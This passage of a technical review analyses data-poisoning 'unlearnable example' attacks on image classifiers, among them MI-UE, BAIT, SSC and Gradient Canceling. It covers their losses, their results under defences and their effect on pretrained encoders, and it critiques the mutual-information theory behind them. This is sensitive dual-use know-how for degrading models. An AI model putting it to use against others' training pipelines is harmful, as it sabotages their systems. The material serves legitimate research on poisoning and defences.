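| Colour only | 32.41% | 42.47% |

This shortcut applies the same colour shift to every picture in a class, so it has no intra-class spread, yet it still resists the defence. Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which makes each class's features more compact, also left accuracy at 70.56% under adversarial training at 8/255, which is lower than the accuracy with entangled features. Overlap is therefore one way to harm an adversarially trained classifier, but a well-separated shortcut can do more damage if the defence can't undo it.

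## Reducing within-class covariance in encoder features

Entangled features and the Bayes-error poison both make classes overlap in an encoder's feature space. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu and colleagues also craft their poison in feature space, but they gather each class into a compact cluster instead. They argue that poisons work by reducing the mutual information between clean and poisoned features, and that making each class more compact is a practical way to do this.

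### Estimating the mutual information

Let Z = g(X) be the features of a clean picture and Z' = g(X') the features of its poisoned version. Their mutual information is

I(Z, Z') = H(Z') − H(Z' | Z),

where H(Z') is the entropy of the poisoned features and H(Z' | Z) is the entropy that remains once the clean features are known. It is zero when the two are independent.

The number of examples needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with the number of features, and ResNet-18 has 512. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a substitute that Goldfeld and Greenewald introduced in *Sliced Mutual Information* (2021). The calculation goes like this:

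1. Take the pictures of one class and compute the clean and poisoned features of each.
2. Draw two random directions, θ and φ. Project the clean features onto θ and the poisoned features onto φ, so that each picture gives a pair of numbers.
3. Sort the pairs into a grid with 100 bins on each axis, and compute the mutual information from the share of pairs in each cell.
4. Average over 2,000 pairs of directions, then over the classes.

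Presumably, g is the encoder of the victim trained on each poisoned set, though the paper does not state this outright. Its table lists the values under the heading of the victim ResNet-18, and the values for the same poison change when the victim trains differently.

The table below orders the training sets by estimated mutual information. SEM is a later error-minimising attack designed to resist adversarial training, and GUE treats the poisoner and the victim as players in a game. TUE minimises CSD, the ratio of spread to distance. MI-UE is Zhu and colleagues' own attack.

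| Training data | Mutual information | ResNet-18, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7122 | 94.45% |
| Random noise | 0.6747 | 94.11% |
| EM | 0.6400 | 24.17% |
| RobustEM | 0.6290 | 22.94% |
| NTGA | 0.6126 | 23.11% |
| TUE | 0.6094 | 11.25% |
| GUE | 0.5895 | 12.04% |
| TAP | 0.5871 | 11.21% |
| SEM | 0.5747 | 14.78% |
| Autoregressive | 0.5622 | 17.41% |
| MI-UE | 0.4969 | 9.95% |

Every effective attack results in lower mutual information than random noise does. Zhu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.7818 between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy.

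### How much the correlation shows

The correlation of 0.7818 includes random noise, which is not an attack, and the paper's own attack, MI-UE, which is designed to reduce mutual information. These two have the lowest and highest rank on both measures, so they raise the correlation. It falls to 0.70 without random noise and to 0.57 for the eight earlier attacks alone. With only eight points, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

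Even the 0.57 correlation comes mostly from a difference between two groups. EM, RobustEM and NTGA reduce mutual information the least and leave accuracy at 23% or 24%. The other five attacks reduce it more and leave accuracy between 11% and 17%. Among those five, the correlation is −0.7, so the attacks that reduce mutual information most tend to do less damage. Autoregressive noise has the lowest mutual information of the eight but leaves accuracy at 17.41%, while TUE has much higher mutual information and leaves accuracy at 11.25%. TUE and NTGA have nearly the same mutual information, yet accuracy is twice as high with NTGA.

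Some of these accuracy differences are too small to mean much. TAP and TUE are 0.04 points apart, and both are close to chance. Differences near chance can change from run to run, so any ranking of the strongest attacks is unreliable.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the same attacks under other training methods, which allows the same calculation for the eight earlier attacks. These methods include Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each picture, and UER, a defence that chooses augmentations adversarially.

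| Victim's training | Range of accuracy losses | Correlation with the fall in mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.28 to 83.24 points | 0.57 |
| Cutout | 69.04 to 84.52 points | 0.29 |
| UER | −0.11 to 23.65 points | 0.76 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | −0.79 to 2.40 points | −0.25 |

The UER result supports the theory most, because with UER some attacks fail and others still work, and the measure separates them fairly well. The last row means little, since adversarial training leaves almost no damage to predict.

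The theory fits less well across training methods, where similar falls in mutual information can accompany very different falls in accuracy. Under standard training, EM lowers mutual information by 0.0722 and accuracy by 70.28 points. Under adversarial training, it lowers mutual information by 0.0731 but accuracy by only 0.53 points. Zhu and colleagues say that the falls in mutual information under adversarial training approach those for random noise, but random noise lowers it by only 0.0524 there, clearly less than EM does.

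### What the estimate leaves out

The averaging over classes removes part of the mutual information, and probably the most important part. A victim that fits its training data has poisoned features that reveal the label almost perfectly. In that case

I(Z, Z') = I(Z, Y) + I(Z, Z' | Y),

where Y is the label. The term I(Z, Y) is what the clean features reveal about the class. The other term is the relation between clean and poisoned features within a class, for example whether the poisoned features still show which dog is in the picture. Zhu and colleagues estimate only this within-class term, because their derivation drops I(Z, Y).

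The estimate omits I(Z, Y), the information most important for classification. The omission would be harmless if clean features always revealed the class, since I(Z, Y) would then be the constant H(Y), or ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten equally common classes. But a successful poison may prevent the victim from learning such features.

Slicing projects the variables, which can only lose information, so the sliced value never exceeds the full value and can fall when the full value does not. *InfoAtlas* (2026) notes that slicing preserves whether two variables are dependent but can lose the structure of that dependence.

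Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, give an example in which mutual information and sliced mutual information move in opposite directions. They rescaled a signal with five strongly correlated components in two ways, then sent it through a noisy channel. Making the components independent gave a mutual information of 7.49 and a sliced value of 0.14. Scaling each component separately, which left them nearly copies of each other, gave a mutual information of 3.04 and a sliced value of 1.83. Sliced mutual information increases when features repeat each other, so a poison could lower it by making the victim's features less repetitive, without destroying any information.

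They also prove that for d independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the sliced value cannot exceed 3/(d − 1), even when the two sets of features are identical. With 512 features, the limit is about 0.006. The clean value in Zhu and colleagues' table is 0.7122, more than a hundred times higher. Highly redundant features may explain part of the gap, but the grid probably inflates the estimate too. The grid has 10,000 cells, while each CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images. By a rough calculation, 5,000 samples of two independent normal variables would score about 0.5 on such a grid, although their true mutual information is zero.

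That inflation depends on how the points fill the grid. If most of them crowd into a few cells, the estimate falls. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) found that earlier binned estimates of the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers had tracked the clustering of pictures from the same class. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that features occupy many cells with a small probability each when they are spread out, and only a few cells when they cluster. Zhu and colleagues' values may likewise partly measure intra-class spread.

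The grid can't fully explain the trends, because Zhu and colleagues found similar ones when they repeated the measurement with three other estimators, though the values differed. One estimator replaces bins with smooth curves, one uses distances to nearest neighbours, and one trains a small network. Entangled features, which barely harm standard training, had high mutual information, close to that of clean data. All of these estimators worked on slices, so their agreement isn't evidence against errors that slicing introduces.

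### The covariance theorem

Mutual information is hard to minimise directly, so Zhu and colleagues look for something easier. Suppose that the poisoned features of each class are close to a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ_Y, with a KL divergence of at most ε. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

I(Z, Z') ≤ (d/2) ln(2πe) + ½ E[ln det Σ_Y] + H(Z' | Z) + E[C_Y]√ε,

where E is an average over classes and C_Y depends on how high and low the density of the poisoned features gets. The determinant det Σ_Y is small when the cluster fills little volume. The first two terms add up to the entropy of the Gaussian. The last term corrects for features that are not quite Gaussian.

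The theorem has the wrong sign on H(Z' | Z). Mutual information equals H(Z') minus H(Z' | Z), and the proof in the paper's appendix also derives a minus sign, although the appendix restates the theorem with a plus. The proof also drops the constant H(Y), for the reason given earlier.

The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. If it could not, the plus sign would only make the bound looser. An example with one class and one feature gives negative entropies. The clean feature Z is Gaussian with variance 3, and the poisoned feature is Z' = Z + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Both features are then divided by ten.

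| | Original features | Features divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of Z' | 4 | 0.04 |
| Entropy of Z' | 2.11 | −0.19 |
| Entropy of Z' given Z | 1.42 | −0.88 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bound as printed | 3.53 | −1.07 |

After the rescaling, the printed theorem would put the mutual information below −1.07, when it is 0.69 and can never be negative.

With the correct sign, the inequality holds once H(Y) is restored, but it no longer supports Zhu and colleagues' conclusion. They treat H(Z' | Z) as a constant, so a smaller covariance must lower the bound on mutual information. In the example, the variance fell to a hundredth of its original value, but the mutual information stayed the same because H(Z') and H(Z' | Z) both fell by ln 10. Holding H(Z' | Z) at 1.42 would give a mutual information of −0.19 − 1.42 = −1.61, which is impossible because mutual information cannot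 be negative. Full mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation of the features, as Semenenko and colleagues also point out, but rescaling the features changes their covariance.

Zhu and colleagues treat H(Z' | Z) as a constant, arguing that it depends only on the poisoning method and the training algorithm. But fixing both also fixes the covariance, and a poisoner who changes δ to shrink the covariance will generally change the conditional entropy too.

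The argument could work under a stronger condition. If the poisoner shrinks only the part of Z' that comes from the clean features and leaves the unrelated part unchanged, both the covariance and the mutual information fall. In the example, reducing the variance contributed by Z from 3 to 0 would lower the mutual information from 0.69 to 0. The theorem does not guarantee that a poison does this.

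A further theorem connects mutual information to accuracy. Under Gaussian assumptions, it bounds the victim's error on clean data by

error on poisoned data − 4I(Z, Z') + 4H(Y) + a measure of how far the two feature distributions differ.

Lower mutual information raises this upper bound on the error, but a higher bound doesn't imply a higher error. The bound is also too loose to be informative here. With ten classes, 4H(Y) is 9.2, and inserting the sliced estimates gives a bound of at least 6.4 for clean data and at least 7.2 for MI-UE, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

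### The loss behind MI-UE

Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE) alternates between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise, as EM does, but uses a different loss for the noise. For picture j in a batch of 512, that loss is

ln(1 + D/S) + ζ ln(1 + sum over k of ‖gⱼ − gₖ‖),

where gⱼ is the feature vector of the poisoned picture j. S is the sum of exp(gⱼ · gₖ/τ) over pictures k of the same class, and D is the same sum over pictures of other classes. Zhu and colleagues describe the products gⱼ · gₖ as cosine similarities, which requires the features to have length one. They set both τ and ζ to 0.1.

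The loss falls when S grows or D shrinks, so the noise turns the features of one class towards a common direction and the features of other classes away from it. Dividing by τ makes the loss sensitive to small differences. For example, raising one same-class cosine from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies its term in S by e², or about 7.4. The between-class part prevents the trivial solution of giving all pictures the same features.

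The second term penalises Euclidean distance, but as printed, its sum runs over the whole batch, so it also pulls different classes together. If the code does the same, this term counteracts the first.

MI-UE makes the classes compact and well separated in a surrogate's feature space. Its loss contains no clean features, so it does not directly minimise the mutual information between clean and poisoned features. TUE similarly makes the classes compact and well separated, but for δ in pixel space. *MTL-UE*, an attack on models that learn several tasks at once, also reduces intra-class variance and increases inter-class separation in embeddings, but its abstract does not explain this in terms of mutual information.

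### Angle against spread

Zhu and colleagues removed each term of the loss in turn and trained ResNet-18 on the resulting poisons.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 9.95% | 1.17% | 1.03% |
| Without the distance term | 10.09% | 2.52% | 1.46% |
| Without the similarity term | 51.65% | 26.72% | 23.38% |

The distance term contributes almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Giving it a larger weight weakens the attack. Accuracy rose to 45.90% when the weight, ζ, was 10.

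The theorem concerns the determinant of the covariance, which Euclidean distance controls more directly than cosine similarity does. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the features (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 although they lie far apart. An attack that works through cosine similarity alone can therefore succeed without making the spread of the raw features small.

Direction might matter more because multiplying a feature vector by a positive number does not change the class predicted by a linear head without constant terms, since every class score is multiplied by the same number. Zhu and colleagues give a related reason: normalisation layers rescale features and can undo a reduction in distance. The poisoner may therefore shrink all distances on the surrogate without making the classes any easier to tell apart.

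However, the ablation does not separate the effect of angle from that of distance. The similarity term compares pictures within a class with pictures in other classes, while the distance term does not. The poor result of 51.65% may come from this missing separation between classes, especially if the distance term also pulls the classes together. A fairer comparison would use CSD computed on the surrogate's features, which is also unaffected by a common rescaling. If CSD worked as well as the cosine loss, the important property would be relative compactness rather than angle.

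### Results on other victims and under defences

MI-UE noise made with ResNet-18 also works on other networks. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 with the strongest of the eight earlier attacks against each victim network.

| Victim | Clean data | Strongest earlier attack | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.16% | 10.01% (TUE) | 9.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.91% | 11.41% (TUE) | 9.93% |
| WRN34-10 | 96.03% | 11.28% (TAP) | 10.68% |
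| Vision transformer | 90.92% | 17.72% (GUE) | 15.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 13.30% (GUE) | 10.80% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12% | 16.97% (GUE) | 14.16% |
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15% | 22.08% (GUE) | 17.82% |

Earlier attacks had already reduced the accuracy of the large convolutional networks to chance, so MI-UE could hardly improve on them. Its consistency is more notable, because it remains effective on the fully connected networks, where autoregressive noise, TAP and TUE lose much or all of their effect. It also works with smaller perturbations, reducing ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.49% with changes of at most 4/255.

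MI-UE can protect a single class by poisoning only that class. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned one class of CIFAR-100, accuracy on it fell from 88% to 1% with MI-UE, 7% with TUE and 86% with GUE. On the ImageNet subset, MI-UE reduced accuracy on the poisoned class from 92% to 16% and on the other 99 classes from 80.31% to 72.61%. For contrastive learning, they crafted the noise under stronger augmentations, and a SimCLR model trained on the poisoned data reached 52.84% accuracy, slightly below the 56.32% with TUE.

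The attack takes about 3.6 hours to generate for CIFAR-10, roughly 1.5 times as long as EM, and about 45 hours for the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10, the attack still works with half the generation time, resulting in 10.25% accuracy.

The results under adversarial training stand out most:

| Change allowed by the defence | Clean data | RobustEM | SEM | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 91.95% | 30.64% | 19.41% | 17.39% |
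| 4/255 | 89.77% | 39.45% | 29.77% | 31.79% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 81.91% | 86.82% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 85.99% | 85.99% | 70.56% |

RobustEM and SEM largely stop working once the defence's perturbation budget reaches 6/255. MI-UE still lowers the victim's accuracy by 42 points at that budget, and by about 14.5 points at 8/255, where the defence's budget matches the poison's. It outperforms entangled features at every budget.

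Zhu and colleagues don't explain this robustness. One possibility is that EM's gradients become small once the surrogate classifies a poisoned picture confidently, while the MI-UE loss keeps pulling the features of a class together and away from other classes. MI-UE's noise might then leave a wider margin for the defence to overcome. A direct test would measure how much a poisoned picture must change before its features leave the class's cluster, for both EM and MI-UE.

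JPEG compression is much more effective than adversarial training. At quality 10, the victim reached 81.93% with MI-UE and 83.12% with clean pictures compressed in the same way. Accuracy with MI-UE exceeded 80% at every quality from 8 to 30, and was 77.55% at quality 6, where clean pictures gave 78.52%. NTGA does less damage than MI-UE without a defence but resisted compression better, with an average accuracy of 79.83% across the settings, compared with 82.65% for MI-UE. Purification also worked, giving an accuracy of 84.86% with D-VAE and 86.18% with AVA, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Compact features on a surrogate thus give no protection if a filter removes the pixel pattern that produces them.

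### Is linear separability an incomplete explanation?

Zhu and colleagues present mutual information as an alternative to linear separability. They note that autoregressive and TAP images are barely easier for a linear model to fit than clean ones, and that linear classifiers trained on poisoned data keep more than 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while deep networks fall to around 10%. They argue that if poisoning worked only through linear shortcuts, linear classifiers should do at least as badly as deep networks.

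This observation needs care because a linear classifier reaches only 39.13% accuracy with clean data, so it can lose only about 29 points before it reaches chance, compared with 84 for ResNet-18. Their claim that shallower networks suffer less from poisoning depends partly on the same difference. For EM, the accuracy loss grows from 7.04 points for the linear model to 70.28 for ResNet-18, and the fall in mutual information grows from 0.0372 to 0.0722. The evidence is cleaner within one architecture family, but the effect is small. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 increases the accuracy loss from EM by about two points, half of which comes from higher clean accuracy.

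MI-UE is a better example for their case. A linear model fits 99.91% of its poisoned pictures without crops or flips, yet a linear victim trained in the ordinary way hardly uses this shortcut, reaching 36.60% on clean pictures, only 2.53 points below clean training. Orthogonal projection, a defence that deletes the directions a linear model relies on, restores accuracy to 85.28% for TUE but only to 19.29% for MI-UE. ResNet-18 must therefore be able to learn some other shortcut from MI-UE noise, although conflicting results for this defence on autoregressive noise make that conclusion less certain.

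The correlations also favour mutual information, though by less than the paper suggests. Zhu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7818 for mutual information, compared with 0.03 for the linear separability of the noise and 0.28 for that of the poisoned images. The two lower figures cover only nine attacks and exclude random noise; on the same nine, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70. Without MI-UE, it falls to 0.57, and the correlation for the separability of the noise is −0.17. Linear separability therefore ranks these attacks worse than mutual information does, but many of its values are so close to 100% that they barely differ.

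### Cause or correlation

If g is the victim's own encoder, the correlation has the same weakness as any other measure taken in features the poison has already shaped. A network that relies on a shortcut will encode the shortcut in poisoned pictures and something else in clean ones, so the two sets of features will be only weakly related. The fall in mutual information would then be a result of the failure, or another way of describing it.

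Compact features can't be harmful by themselves. Goldfeld and colleagues found that features of the same class also cluster during ordinary training, and gave evidence that this clustering may not be causally related to good performance on new data. Accuracy on clean test images depends on whether they land in the right clusters, which the covariance of the poisoned features doesn't measure.

Zhu and colleagues ran one experiment that comes closer to an intervention. They trained an additional network to estimate mutual information and penalised noise that produced a high estimate.

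| Poison | Mutual information | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.6400 | 24.17% |
| EM with the penalty | 0.5336 | 15.62% |
| TAP | 0.5871 | 11.21% |
| TAP with the penalty | 0.5183 | 10.01% |

Both attacks became stronger as mutual information fell, which is better evidence than a correlation between attacks with different designs. TAP had little room to improve, so most of this evidence comes from the change in EM. But EM with the penalty has lower mutual information than any of the eight earlier attacks, and four of them still do more damage. The penalty may also have changed other properties of the noise, and the experiment has no control for this, such as a second network of the same size with a penalty unrelated to mutual information.

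The success of MI-UE supports a narrower causal claim, that making classes compact and separate in a surrogate's features causes victims to fail. The victims fail after training from scratch, even with architectures quite different from the surrogate's. The poisoner creates this compactness before the victim trains, so the victim's training can't have caused it. The result doesn't show that lower mutual information causes the failure, since the loss doesn't use the clean features.

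To separate the two explanations, one could use a fixed encoder trained on clean data to craft two sets of noise that make the classes equally compact and equally far apart. The small differences left within a class would still identify the individual clean picture in only one of the sets. If both sets damaged new victim models equally, compactness would explain the harm, and the fall in mutual information would be a by-product.

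## Encoders that already hold or still learn the real features

Nearly every victim model discussed so far started from random weights, so it had to learn the real features and the shortcut at the same time. Many people instead start from a pretrained network, whose encoder can already separate aeroplanes from dogs before training on poisoned images. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues tested how much pretraining weakens EM noise on CIFAR-10. They used contrastive learning without labels to pretrain a ResNet-18 encoder on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet.

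| Victim | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, EM | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.42% | 18.89% |
| Pretrained, all weights trained | 95.22% | 68.79% | 95.09% | 66.05% |
| Pretrained, only the linear head trained | 89.71% | 82.16% | 93.03% | 85.15% |

The first row comes from Huang and colleagues' original EM paper. In the last row, the poisoner crafted the noise on the same frozen encoder that the victim used, but accuracy fell by less than eight points.

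A likely reason is that EM noise lowers the loss for the correct label, and in an encoder that already separates the classes, the easiest way to do that is to move a dog's features further into the dog region. In the one-feature Gaussian example, this would move the class means from ±1 to ±2 without changing the spread. Because the extra separation is along a direction that already distinguishes the real classes, the best boundary would stay at zero and clean accuracy would stay at 84.1%.

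### Existing poisons on pretrained victims

Li and colleagues, who developed BAIT, compared several attacks on networks pretrained on ImageNet, training all the weights rather than just the head. The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
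| EM | 16.42% | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
| TUE | 10.67% | 82.72% | 55.20% | 41.15% |
| RobustEM | 15.18% | 74.46% | 55.22% | 76.45% |
| Random patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 36.98% | 38.91% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 23.17% | 54.09% | 39.68% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

TUE, which minimises the ratio of spread to distance, was the strongest of the older attacks on randomly initialised networks, but it lowered the pretrained CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy by only 1.4 points. The random patches also form compact clusters, yet they kept much more of their effect, so compactness in pixels doesn't predict which attacks still work after pretraining. GUE did well on CIFAR-10 but not against larger networks, as a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% accuracy.

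The clean baseline of 84.10% is about ten points below what ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from scratch. Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, and such small steps may help preserve the pretrained features. But this can't be the whole explanation, because EM was similarly weak in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where the pretrained networks reached 95% on clean data.

Li and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can already link real content to labels, so it needn't rely on the shortcut. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily. A pretrained network's weights also moved about as far on EM data as on clean data, and its accuracy on clean test pictures rose along with its training accuracy. The layer replacement is the best evidence here because it changes the victim network directly.

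If this explanation is right, pretrained features should help more when they suit the new task. The results are mostly consistent with this. Under TUE poisoning, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 82.26% accuracy after pretraining on CIFAR-100, which contains similar objects, but only 49.00% after pretraining on house numbers. Under EM, the figures were 48.58% and 28.33%. But for a CIFAR-100 classifier under EM, pretraining on house numbers helped more, giving 62.57% compared with 33.67% after pretraining on CIFAR-10.

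Giving the poisoner a pretrained surrogate hardly helped the older attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.82% to 59.84% under EM and from 82.72% to 82.65% under TUE. RobustEM benefited more, lowering accuracy to 56.08%, but still left most of it intact.

### How BAIT chooses wrong targets

BAIT makes noise that can override real content in a pretrained network. It alternates between two problems:

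inner: minimise over θ the loss L(f(xⁱ + δⁱ; θ), yⁱ);
outer: minimise over δ the loss L(f(xⁱ + δʲ; θ), yʲ), with j ≠ i.

xⁱ is a picture of class i, and δⁱ is the noise for that class. The inner step trains the surrogate on dog pictures with dog noise, labelled "dog", as the victim will train. The outer step adds cat noise to a dog picture and adjusts the noise until the surrogate classifies the picture as a cat. Before each adjustment, the surrogate takes a trial training step, so the poisoner can account for how training will change the surrogate.

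Unlike TAP, BAIT pairs pictures with wrong classes only while crafting the noise. The released data has cat noise on cat pictures, so the noise matches the label.

A generator network makes noise for individual pictures, and BAIT averages it over each class, so the resulting noise has no spread within a class. Fixed random patterns have none either, so BAIT's noise must differ from them by being stronger relative to the real features. During crafting, the surrogate's accuracy on clean pictures first rose with its accuracy on poisoned ones, then fell towards chance.

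The choice of wrong class changes over three stages:

1. The wrong class that the surrogate scores highest, which is the easiest to reach.
2. A random wrong class.
3. The wrong class that the surrogate scores lowest, which is the hardest to reach.

| Stages used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 23.68% | 35.75% | 21.75% |
| First and second | 20.60% | 23.94% | 16.58% |
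| All three | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

The first stage alone beats nearly all the older attacks. The later stages help too, but each normally adds 30 epochs of optimisation on CIFAR, or 20 on SVHN, so some of the gain may come from optimising the poison for longer. A fairer comparison would run each choice of target for the same total time and include the third stage on its own.

BAIT doesn't seem to need pretrained features to craft its noise. With a randomly initialised surrogate, the pretrained victim's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 22.83%, about two points higher than with a pretrained surrogate. This suggests that the objective matters more than access to similar weights. However, the experiments don't separate the effect of the wrong targets from the effects of the generator and the averaging, which would require running all of BAIT with correct targets.

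A few clean pictures restore much of the lost accuracy, as they do for victims trained from scratch. The pretrained victim reached 67.57% when trained only on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, and 71.88% when the other 90% was included after being poisoned by BAIT. Pictures poisoned by TUE helped the scraper far more, raising accuracy to 82.97%.

### Which layers the victim freezes

A victim may also freeze some pretrained layers and train the rest. Wang and colleagues, who introduced channel-level perturbations, tested this on ResNet-18, whose main layers form four consecutive blocks.

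| Training data | From scratch | Blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 93.42% | 95.21% | 90.54% |
| EM | 18.47% | 43.15% | 55.48% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 29.34% | 67.12% |
| RobustEM | 17.25% | 24.83% | 29.38% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 12.41% | 33.61% | 79.27% |

Freezing early blocks protects the victim much more than freezing late ones. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for several attacks on a pretrained ResNet-18. The pattern is clearest for autoregressive noise, probably because a network can't tune frozen early filters to the noise's rule.

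Wang and colleagues describe the frozen layers as a semantic filter that passes natural content and suppresses the noise. They compared the features of clean and poisoned pictures at each depth. In networks trained from scratch, the two sets of features became less alike with depth. With frozen early layers, their cosine similarity stayed above 0.98 in the first two stages. They also measured the relative change

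‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖,

where Φ is the output of a given layer. It grew with depth after training from scratch but stayed small in the frozen case.

These measurements don't show that the shortcut disappears. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees, or a displacement of roughly a fifth of the feature vector's length. If the features of every picture in a class move in the same direction, and clean pictures vary little in that direction, later layers could still use the displacement to predict the label. With the first two blocks frozen, EM noise lowers accuracy from 90.54% to 64.93%, so some of its signal passes through those blocks.

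The network trained from scratch could also learn to amplify the noise, which a frozen layer can't do. A useful control would freeze untrained early layers. If they protected the victim model equally well, the benefit would come from freezing rather than from any match with natural images.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better support to the filtering account. During pretraining, they attached small classifiers to the early layers so that those layers had to predict classes by themselves. As they raised the weight on this extra loss from 1 to 7, the victim's accuracy on EM data rose from 66.47% to 80.57%. Poisoning was weaker when the early layers held more class information, although some of the gain could come from better features for clean images.

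### Crafting noise that passes the early layers

The poisoner can respond by freezing layers in the surrogate as well. When the surrogate shared the victim's exact pretrained weights and kept its earliest layers fixed, the noise held the victim's accuracy to 28.19%, even with the victim's first two blocks frozen. Accuracy was 80.11% when the surrogate instead trained only its first two blocks. The first noise worked less well on victims with other pretrained weights, which reached 45% or more, including networks of the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet in a different way.

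Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), Wang and colleagues' channel-level method, is meant to transfer better. A channel is the map that one filter produces across the picture. For two channels a and b, the Gram matrix contains the sum over all positions of their activations multiplied together, so it records which filters respond in the same places. SSC trains its surrogate to minimise

L(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖Gram(g(x + δ)) − Gram(g_ref(x))‖²,

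where g is the surrogate's early part and g_ref is the corresponding part of a fixed pretrained network. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second rewards the surrogate for giving poisoned pictures the same channel statistics as the reference network gives clean ones. The poisoner then adjusts δ to lower the classification loss.

The published algorithm uses the Gram term only to update the surrogate's weights, so the term doesn't force the noise to resemble natural content, although the paper's description suggests it does. The term may mainly keep the surrogate's early layers close to the pretrained ones, much as freezing them does, but without tying the noise to one exact set of weights.

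| Victim's initialisation, CIFAR-10 | EM | RobustEM | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.47% | 17.25% | 12.34% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 50.42% | 32.96% |
| Pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet | 53.63% | 32.75% | 22.68% |
| Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 57.71% | 52.48% | 38.27% |

The pretrained victims in this table kept their first convolution and first block frozen. SSC is clearly more effective against them than the older attacks, though it leaves accuracy well above chance. It also transferred to other networks pretrained on ImageNet, with accuracies of 27.95% for DenseNet-121 and 42.17% for VGG-11. Without pretraining, NTGA did slightly more damage than SSC on CIFAR-10 and considerably more on Tiny-ImageNet.

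### Moving the linear head with a few injected points

If the encoder stays frozen, a poisoner can damage only the linear head. Lu and colleagues studied this case with a different kind of poison, which adds a small number of training points to the clean ones. Their attacker knows the training data, the encoder's weights and the victim's procedure. They tested two settings, training only the head in both. In "fine-tuning", the encoder was pretrained on the same images that the head was trained on. In transfer learning, the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet and the head was then trained on CIFAR-10.

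Their strongest input-space attack, Gradient Canceling, first chooses a bad head ω̂. It then looks for poison points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data:

∇L(clean data; ω̂) + ∇L(poison points; ω̂) = 0.

Once the sum is zero, the gradient doesn't push the head away from ω̂. A small poison needs unusual points to reach that sum, because a few points must balance the gradients of many. With 3% poison, 1,500 points have to balance 50,000. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, one point's gradient is (p − y)zᵀ, where z is its feature vector, p the predicted probabilities and y the one-hot label. The length of p − y can't exceed √2, so a larger gradient requires a longer feature vector.

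Without constraints, those 1,500 points lowered accuracy from 89.71% to 60.17% in fine-tuning and from 93.03% to 53.68% in transfer learning. But their values were about 100 and 290 times larger than those of clean pictures, and the pictures looked like noise. Lu and colleagues then clipped the values to the normal range and penalised distance from a real picture. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowered accuracy.

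| Method, with 3% poison | Fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Pictures without constraints | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Pictures with constraints | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, outliers removed | – | 7.21 |

The first row isn't a practical attack, since a poisoner normally supplies pictures, not features. But it shows that the poison features needn't be extreme. They were only about four times larger than normal ones, and they were in the normal range when the poison set was at least 20% as large as the clean set.

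The difficulty is finding a picture that produces those features. Decoder inversion trains a network to turn features back into pictures. Feature matching instead starts from the real picture whose features lie nearest the target z* and solves

minimise over x the sum (γ/2)‖g(x) − z*‖² + (β/2)‖x − x₀‖²,

where g is the frozen encoder, x₀ is the starting picture, γ weights the match in features and β weights the resemblance in pixels. The table uses β = 0.25. Lowering β to 0.05 raised the loss in fine-tuning from 6.30 points to 14.37, but the pictures became visibly noisy and their values reached 5.5 times the normal range.

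The large loss in transfer learning also came mostly from conspicuous pictures. Of the 1,500 pictures, 181 had abnormally large values, and removing them cut the loss from 21.53 points to 7.21.

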